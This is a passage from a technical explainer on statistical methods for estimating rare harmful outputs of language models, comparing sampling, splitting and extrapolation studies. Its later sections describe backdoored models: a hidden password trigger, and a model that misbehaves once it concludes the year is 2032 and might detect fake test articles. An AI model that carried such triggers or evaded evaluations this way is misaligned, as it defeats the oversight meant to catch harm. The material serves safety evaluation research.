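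Liu and colleagues group early texts by the model's internal activity, then switch at a later checkpoint to the score that defines the failure. They don't use that score from the start because the first few words of a story may score as harmless whether or not the story later turns toxic. The internal activity can contain signs of what the model will write later.

### About twice as efficient at best

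In one test, the researchers used a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often it would continue a story about a girl and a mysterious cabinet with text that a classifier scored as toxic. This happened 13 times in about a million ordinary samples, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each of their estimates used 14,336 samples.

| How the texts were grouped | Share of final texts that were toxic | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
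|---|---|---|
| Internal activity (average of layer 4), then score | 77% | 2.16 times |
| Internal activity (layer 3 and final layer), then score | 54% | 2.02 times |
| Internal activity (layer 3, latest token), then score | 54% | 1.01 times |
| Failure score alone | 97% | 0.38 times |
| Random groups | 0.1% | 0.18 times |

Grouping by the failure score alone produced the most toxic texts but was worse than plain sampling, probably because many of those texts shared the same few beginnings, some of them the wrong ones. The effective sample size didn't reveal this problem because it doesn't account for shared beginnings. It was about 750 for both this grouping and the best one.

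Even with the best grouping, a single estimate was typically off by about 160% of the true rate, compared with 237% for plain sampling. The twofold gain is uncertain because it is the best result from several groupings and was calculated from the spread of 40 repeated estimates.

They also report that the average estimate with one grouping was within 1% of the reference. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because the reference is based on 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of about 28%.

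Another test used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 answers per estimate. Liu and colleagues compared their method with two that use altered proposals, including the one by Angell and colleagues, and it came closest to the reference in all three categories they highlight. They didn't list the precision of plain sampling with the same number of answers, but it follows from the standard error formula:

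| Type of request | Reference rate | Weighted Ensemble (average and spread) | Expected spread of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble was clearly more precise only for illegal goods, the category where harmful answers were rarest. Each category had five repeats, so the measured spreads are rough. The method also produced few additional harmful answers here. For hate and harassment, 2.3% of its answers were harmful, which is lower than the model's ordinary rate.

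### Changing the definition of failure

Safety teams sometimes widen their definition of harm after a test. With Weighted Ensemble, they can apply the new definition to the old texts and add up the weights of the texts that meet it. The new estimate is still unbiased, because the original model wrote the texts and their weights don't depend on what counts as a failure.

When the definition of failure is widened, an importance sampling proposal may produce very few of the texts that the new definition adds. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the minimum toxicity score that counted as a failure from 5 to 3, without drawing new samples. The rates in the table are per 100,000 stories.

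| Score that counts as a failure | Reference rate | Weighted Ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 12.1 |

The proposal was designed for scores of 5 and above, so it missed more than half of the failures under the widest definition. Mixing in samples from the original model would have reduced this problem. Weighted Ensemble has a related limit. If the new definition adds a different kind of harm, such as revealing private data, the estimate would be unbiased but perhaps no more precise than plain sampling, because the method copied stories that looked toxic.

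### Splitting in a model's internal activity

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu make small changes to the numbers inside the model instead of the text. They use the same small models and test cases as Wu and Hilton, where a failure means that the model ranks a particular target token first. Just before choosing a token, the model has summarized its input as 512 numbers, called activations. Their score is the model's score for the target token minus its highest score for any other token, so a failure occurs when the difference is above zero.

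The researchers first run 65,536 ordinary inputs through the model and fit a probability distribution to the resulting activations. They then apply splitting to a population of 2,000 activations. Each step keeps the 40% closest to failure, copies them and makes 900 small moves from each copy. The moves follow the fitted distribution, and the program rejects any that fall below the current threshold. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 23 steps.

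Estimates for the same token hardly changed between runs, but the errors varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and type of input. Noise between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. Most of the error was therefore bias, so getting the same answer in repeated runs does not show that the answer is accurate.

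Much of the worst bias seems to come from the fitted distribution. The researchers tried several distributions for 12 target tokens on inputs made of hexadecimal characters. With an ordinary bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with the heavier-tailed curve they normally use, and to zero with an even heavier tail. A tester measuring a real rare failure wouldn't know which curve to choose. The search can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

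### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu compared their method with Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which extrapolates from ordinary activations, after fixing a bug in its public code that had made it less accurate. The result depended on how they scored mistakes. For a true rate p and an estimate q, their loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = q.

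The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two count about equally, and α = 2 gives nearly the Itakura-Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. Leaving out ε, the losses are:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
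| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Splitting's estimates were more evenly spread around the true rates, but a few were far too low. Quadratic Logit Decomposition's estimates were mostly too high. The next table shows both methods' average losses over eight types of input.

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Decomposition, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Decomposition, α = 2 |
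|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,000 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,500 | 860 |

Splitting did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but much worse when underestimates were penalized more heavily. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6, which would penalize deep underestimates even more. Neither method was accurate, since an average loss of 17 at α = 1.5 is about what a tester would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of 100.

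The importance sampling methods of Wu and Hilton scored far worse than both, with average losses between 225 and 707 at α = 1.5, because they often returned zero. They did well in the original study after an adjustment that used known failure rates. Parulekar and Liu left out that adjustment.

Splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers removed the tokens with the least reliable reference rates, splitting no longer performed best on every model. It took 300 to 400 times as long per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

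### Random walks toward extreme texts

Jake McAllister Dorman and colleagues used a related approach in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They used Markov chains (random walks in which each step depends only on the current state) that increasingly favor extreme texts, rather than dropping every text below a threshold. They asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, as measured by a score that roughly corresponds to a school grade.

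At each step, the program cuts the current story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts an ending that makes the story harder to read. If the new ending lowers the score by s, the program accepts it with probability

e^(−λs),

where a larger λ means a stronger preference for difficult texts. At λ = 1, for example, it accepts a story two grades easier about 14% of the time. The researchers raise λ in ten stages and start each stage from the last story of the previous one.

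The stories at neighboring stages overlap in difficulty. Because it is known how strongly each stage favors each score, this overlap can be used to convert frequencies at one stage into frequencies at the next. A statistical method from chemistry combines all the stages with some ordinary samples to estimate how common each score is in normal use.

Using about 400 million tokens, the method reached scores that never appeared in more than four million stories sampled the ordinary way with a similar number of tokens. It also gave much narrower confidence intervals for the rarest scores, but some of those estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the chains. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Estimates for scores that ordinary sampling never produced can't be checked against an independent reference.

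Many of the extreme stories were also not difficult in the usual sense. In one, a character's name became the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so it rates such a string as very advanced writing. A search guided by a harm score could find similar flaws in the score, so people need to read the texts that determine the estimate.

This random walk never found the three rarest words in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, and it had little effect even on the more common ones. A word with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 appeared in about 6.7 of every 100,000 texts from the walk, so an estimate from 128,000 texts relied on about nine that contained the word. The strongest preference tested was λ = 1, and a schedule tuned to each word might have done better.

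The results also show a limit of having the original model write every continuation. Splitting can find beginnings that make a rare word more likely, but the model still has to generate that word. If the word has only a one in 10,000 chance even after the best beginning, the last step takes tens of thousands of continuations.

Copying promising beginnings can also reduce variety too much. Yang and colleagues tested a method that looked two tokens ahead and made more copies of texts where the target word was becoming more likely. On ten words with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of plain sampling, because the copies were concentrated on a few beginnings. Weighted Ensemble partly protects against this by keeping some texts in every group.

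### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Groups of texts with similar prospects, which worked best with access to the model's internal activity | At best about 2 times as efficient at a rate of 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Splitting in activations | The model's internal activity and a well-fitted distribution | Estimates for rates down to one in a billion, some of them 1,000 times too low |
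| Markov chains | A smooth score and the ability to rewrite endings | Much narrower intervals for rare readability scores, but no sightings of words rarer than one in 100,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment (importance sampling) | The model's weights and a training signal | About 950 times as efficient for words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million |

The gains in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the events differ in rarity. Iterative Unalignment's gain was 11-fold to 35-fold for three-word events only three to ten times rarer than the toxic stories. Weighted Ensemble's gain was twofold without any training, though for a different kind of failure.

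Dorman and colleagues' method needs only the text a model writes, so an outside tester could use it if the developer lets users supply the beginning of an answer. Weighted Ensemble can also work with this access if it groups by the failure score alone, but in the story test that grouping did worse than plain sampling.

Splitting may have an advantage for agents that work for hours. Importance weights can become extremely variable when the probabilities of thousands of tokens are altered, whereas splitting doesn't alter them. It also saves computation by restarting from a milestone instead of the beginning. But the published tests used short texts or single tokens, so this advantage is still untested for long-running agents.

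A tester can check the early steps against plain sampling. In the driving example, the estimated rate after three steps is one in 1,000, and 100,000 ordinary drives would measure it with a relative error of about 10%. The tester should also repeat the whole procedure from new starting runs, because runs that share ancestors make a single estimate look more precise than it is. Ten repeats would take 60,000 drives under the ideal assumptions, which is 1/300 of the 18 million needed for plain sampling. If the repeats disagree, the copies were too alike or too few, but even repeats that agree may all have missed the same sudden failure.

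## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Splitting approaches a rare failure step by step, but its last step still has to produce some failures. With extrapolation, the tester instead measures failures where they are common, fits a trend, and extends it to rates that would take too many runs to measure. Hydrologists do the same when they use 50 years of river levels to estimate the height of a flood that happens once in 500 years.

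The argument has three premises:

1. In the range that the tester can measure, failures follow a regular pattern.
2. The pattern continues into the range that the tester can't measure.
3. The causes of the common failures also produce the rare ones.

Testers can confirm the regular pattern directly by measurement. To check whether it continues, they can set aside the rarest results and try to predict them from the others, but this doesn't test the pattern for anything rarer than the results set aside. For those rarer cases, the main reason to expect the pattern to continue is that the causes stay the same. The flood estimate is sound if the worst floods come from heavier versions of ordinary rain, but useless if the worst flood comes from a dam breaking upstream, because 50 years of river levels can't be used to judge the dam's condition.

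### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

Each prompt has some probability of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for up to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind many flood estimates. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of curve, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. They convert each probability p into a score,

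score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. If the assumption is right, then among the highest scores

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = b − a × score,

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend it to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts draws a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4. If the line is straight, the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

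| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.2 | 6.5% |

The theory allows three types of curve. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with the training of language models, where adding computing power reduces errors in a similarly regular way. The theory describes what happens as the number of prompts grows without limit, so it can't show that 1,000 are enough.

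### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse such tasks wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers tried to predict how four models would respond. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in a sample. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

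| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Using only the highest scores was clearly better, which suggests that the riskiest prompts follow a pattern that isn't visible in the average prompt. The line also underestimated the riskiest prompt less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. That figure comes from at most 76 forecasts, because there were only enough prompts for one test of that size per question and model.

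Much of the error came from random variation between samples. When the researchers averaged the forecasts from 1,000 random samples, which a developer with only one sample can't do, the error in the second row fell from 0.80 to 0.38, or from about 6-fold to 2.4-fold.

In most of these tests, a "harmful answer" was one particular sentence of instructions. The researchers could calculate its probability without sampling, but a model could give the same information in many other ways. They therefore ran a smaller test with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, looking for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

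They also tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the sample made the model favor the bad option, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was off by 14 percentage points on average. The bell-curve forecast was off by 18 points, so the advantage was smaller here.

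### Extending the line to a billion prompts

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had measured. They think the method would work for billions of prompts, because the line would extend only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But small errors in the slope matter more the further the line extends. In the example, the line predicts that one prompt in about 2.4 billion will fail more than half the time. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had failed with a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the prediction would be one in 3.9 trillion. A threefold change in one measurement would change the forecast 1,600-fold. A line through ten points is less sensitive to any one of them, but it still depends on only ten prompts.

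A cause of failure that is missing from the sample can distort the extrapolation more than an error in the slope. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 is in a language that the safety training left out, and the model answers half of these harmfully. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them. Its ten riskiest prompts could lie exactly on a line that predicts a failure probability of 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. But those 100,000 prompts would include about five in the neglected language, each with a failure probability of 50%. This could happen even if the sample and the 100,000 prompts came from the same distribution.

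### Predicting some rewrites from others

The forecasts need a failure probability for each prompt, which is hard to measure when whole answers count. Angell and colleagues suggest getting these probabilities from importance sampling. They tested a related forecast on the 7,725 rewritten requests, with a random 30% of the rewrites used to predict the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of the first group with a failure probability of t or less, then the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

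1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions agreed well with the results for the other group. This is good evidence that a few thousand prompts can represent a larger set from the same source, but it doesn't test extrapolation. The researchers used the observed shares directly instead of fitting a curve to the extremes, so the formula assigns zero probability to a new prompt being riskier than every prompt in the first group. But with a 30–70 split, the riskiest rewrite overall has a 70% chance of being in the second group.

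The two groups were also very similar. If the researchers split the rewrites individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request had some rewrites in each group, so the test covered new wordings but hardly any new requests. The researchers used importance sampling to estimate the failure probabilities in both groups. If that method missed some kind of harmful answer, it would probably have missed it in both, and the prediction would still have looked accurate.

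### Blending a model with a less safe one

A tester can also extrapolate from one model to another. Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses a less safe variant of the tested model, as importance sampling often does. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method blends the scores of the two models at every token:

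blended score = s × original's score + (1 − s) × variant's score.

The blend is the unsafe variant at s = 0 and the original model at s = 1. The tester measures how often each of several blends complies with a harmful request, plots the logarithm of that rate against s, and extends a straight line through the points to s = 1.

There is a simple case in which the line should be nearly straight. If the model decides between refusing and complying with a single token, the odds of complying are

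(odds in the original)ˢ × (odds in the variant)¹⁻ˢ,

so their logarithm changes in a straight line as s increases. For rare failures, the odds are almost the same as the probability. This fits what the method's developers found, which is that the line was roughly straight where compliance was well below 100%, and they fitted it only to blends that complied less than half the time. Real answers involve many tokens, so the straight line is an observation and not a theorem.

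The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a variant whose internal direction associated with refusal had been removed. From the 200 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, they took those the original model never complied with in 100 tries and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Logit Path Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. It also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling tested lacked the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights stable.

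The measure of success was AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates and would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low. The result supports using the method to find the requests that most need further testing, but it isn't evidence that an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 is accurate.

Which group a request falls into is also uncertain. A request with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of ending up in the group without failures. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 100,000, it would move 63% of the perfectly safe requests into the group with failures.

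The fitting procedure may also push the estimates up. The tester tries blends that are progressively closer to the original model and stops at the first one that never complies in, say, 100 runs. A blend with a true rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of complying at least once, and when it does, its measured rate averages 1.3%. Blends near the end of the line are therefore included only if they happened to comply, which overstates their rates and makes the line too flat.

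### A variant that fails in other words

The line also leads to the wrong rate if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives away a dangerous recipe as a numbered list once in 10 million answers, and hides it in a short story twice in a million. The variant gives the list 90% of the time, but its chance of writing the story is still two in a million. If a single token decides between refusal, list and story, the blends behave as follows:

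| Share of the original, s | Lists per million answers | Stories per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 188,000 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 5,900 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 |

In the blends that a tester can feasibly measure, practically every failure is a list. A line fitted to the blends between 0.2 and 0.4 is almost straight and predicts about 0.2 failures per million, a tenth of the true rate of 2.1. The pattern changes only at about s = 0.8, where stories become as common as lists among the failures. To detect that change, the tester would have to measure a rate of about 7 in a million, and the method is meant to avoid measuring rates that low.

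Testers can partly check the extrapolation by repeating it with a second variant, made unsafe in a different way. If the two extrapolations give very different failure rates, at least one of the variants is a poor guide to the original model. It also helps to read the failures from several blends. If the kind of failure changes as failures become rarer, the tester has reason to distrust the line even while it still looks straight.

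### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition extrapolates from a model's internal activity to estimate how often random inputs lead to a particular token. They first tried to fit a bell curve to the model's scores, but the curve didn't capture the rare extremes that matter (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

The new method runs ordinary inputs through the model and records the activations just before the model chooses a token. It rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each activation into the part along one chosen direction related to the target and the part that remains. It then combines the first part of every activation with the second part of every activation. This turns n activations into n² combinations, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion. Sorting lets the program count the failures among them without checking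 each one.

Combining parts taken from different inputs can reveal a failure that no input in the sample produced. If a part from one input strongly favors the target token and a part from another leaves the competing tokens unusually weak, the target may outscore them when the program combines the two. The estimated failure rate is the share of combinations in which this happens, and it is right on average if the two parts are independent.

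But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Suppose the push toward the target is strong for 1% of inputs, the competitors are weak for another 1%, and the two occur together only once in a billion inputs. Their correlation is only −0.01, yet the method would estimate the rate at 1 in 10,000. If the two always occurred together, they would be strongly correlated, and the rescaling would account for much of their dependence.

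Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point to this difference between being uncorrelated and being independent as a source of bias. They note that language model activations contain extreme values, whose effects can remain after the rescaling. In their tests, the method's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. They suggest that overestimating can be the safer error when auditing for catastrophic risks, but that false alarms may matter more in other uses.

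The method overestimates on average, but its estimate is too low if the two parts produce a failure together more often than they would by chance. The estimate therefore isn't an upper limit, and a tester can't tell from it alone whether it is too high or too low.

### Estimates that don't search for failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, has since tried to calculate rare outcomes directly from a network's weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights and random inputs. They start from the known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network.

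The full distribution of a layer's values is too complicated to track, so the method tracks summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The method ignores all cumulants above some order K. For networks of fixed depth with random weights, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in a layer.

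To test rare events, the researchers calculated the probability that a network's output would exceed a high threshold. They used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and gave each method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of plain sampling. With that many runs, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Their method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it was better than all the alternatives they tried down to roughly 1 in 57 million.

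Unlike extending a trend in observed failures, this calculation uses the weights that would produce the rare event. It still needs an assumption about the cumulants it ignores. In a network with random weights, these are usually small because nothing has arranged the neurons to act together, as training does. Wu and colleagues regard trained networks as a key open problem and expect that a method for them would need information about how training shaped the weights. Even with random weights, the calculation's advantage over sampling shrank as they added layers.

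Hilton describes a bolder conjecture behind this work, that some calculation using the structure of a problem should be able to estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well. Hilton adds that someone may have to point out the structure first. For example, a network can contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its behavior on a secret signal, and there may be no efficient way to discover it from the weights.

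### Triggers that give no warning

Extrapolating from common failures can miss a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the user's message contains a secret password, which the model recognizes by a cryptographic hash that is practically impossible to reverse. An almost correct password has a completely different hash, so the model treats a message containing it like any other. Evaluators then have no milder failures to extrapolate from, and a less safe variant of the model, made by removing refusals, may not reveal the backdoor either.

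An estimate close to zero would still be right for ordinary users, because almost nobody types the password by chance. But the person who planted the backdoor can trigger it every time, so the failure rate on ordinary inputs is the wrong measure of that danger.

Hilton's main example is a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. Present-day traffic contains no failures, and the trend in any measured quantity could stay flat until the day nearly every conversation goes wrong. An estimate of zero would again be correct for the inputs tested, but it would not apply to those the model will eventually receive.

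A tester could look for such behavior by writing newspaper articles dated 2032, but the model might detect that the details are inconsistent. Hilton proposes randomizing details such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible articles are convincing. The tester then needs only an estimate good enough to show that the failure rate over these articles isn't zero. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail, each is active for one article in 1,000, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. A method that correctly modeled this part of the network could estimate the rate at about one in a billion without finding an article that triggers the misbehavior.

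That figure would reveal the danger but wouldn't predict how often the failure will happen, because in 2032 every real newspaper will have all three details right, so the three neurons will be active together. Quadratic Logit Decomposition couldn't take even the first step unless the three checks had a detectable effect on the activations it uses, which come from the end of the network.

### Whether searching does better

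Importance sampling and splitting, which search for failures, can't find the password either, because no partial success guides the search. They would also miss the 2032 behavior if they were run only on present-day inputs. These two examples are therefore not a reason to prefer searching over extrapolation.

Importance sampling would have the same trouble as Logit Path Extrapolation if it drew all its answers from the variant. But the tester can train another proposal on a broader signal or mix in answers from the original model, and a single story would then get the correct weight. Extrapolation can't be corrected this way, because one story among thousands of lists barely changes the fitted line. Importance sampling also has a better record at very low rates. Yang and colleagues checked theirs against independently measured rates down to one in a billion, though only for simple events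 such as the appearance of a word. The test of Logit Path Extrapolation relied on 100,000 runs per request and didn't score the estimated rates.

Extrapolation can still be useful when a search is impractical, as long as the tester limits the claim to the kind of failure measured. Plain runs can then bound the rate of all failures together. If the original model in the recipe example gives 100,000 answers without a failure, the rule of three puts that rate below 30 per million. The tester can report about 0.2 per million for failures of the kind that the variant shares, and at most 30 per million for all kinds. The true rate of 2.1 per million is about ten times the first figure but well below the second.
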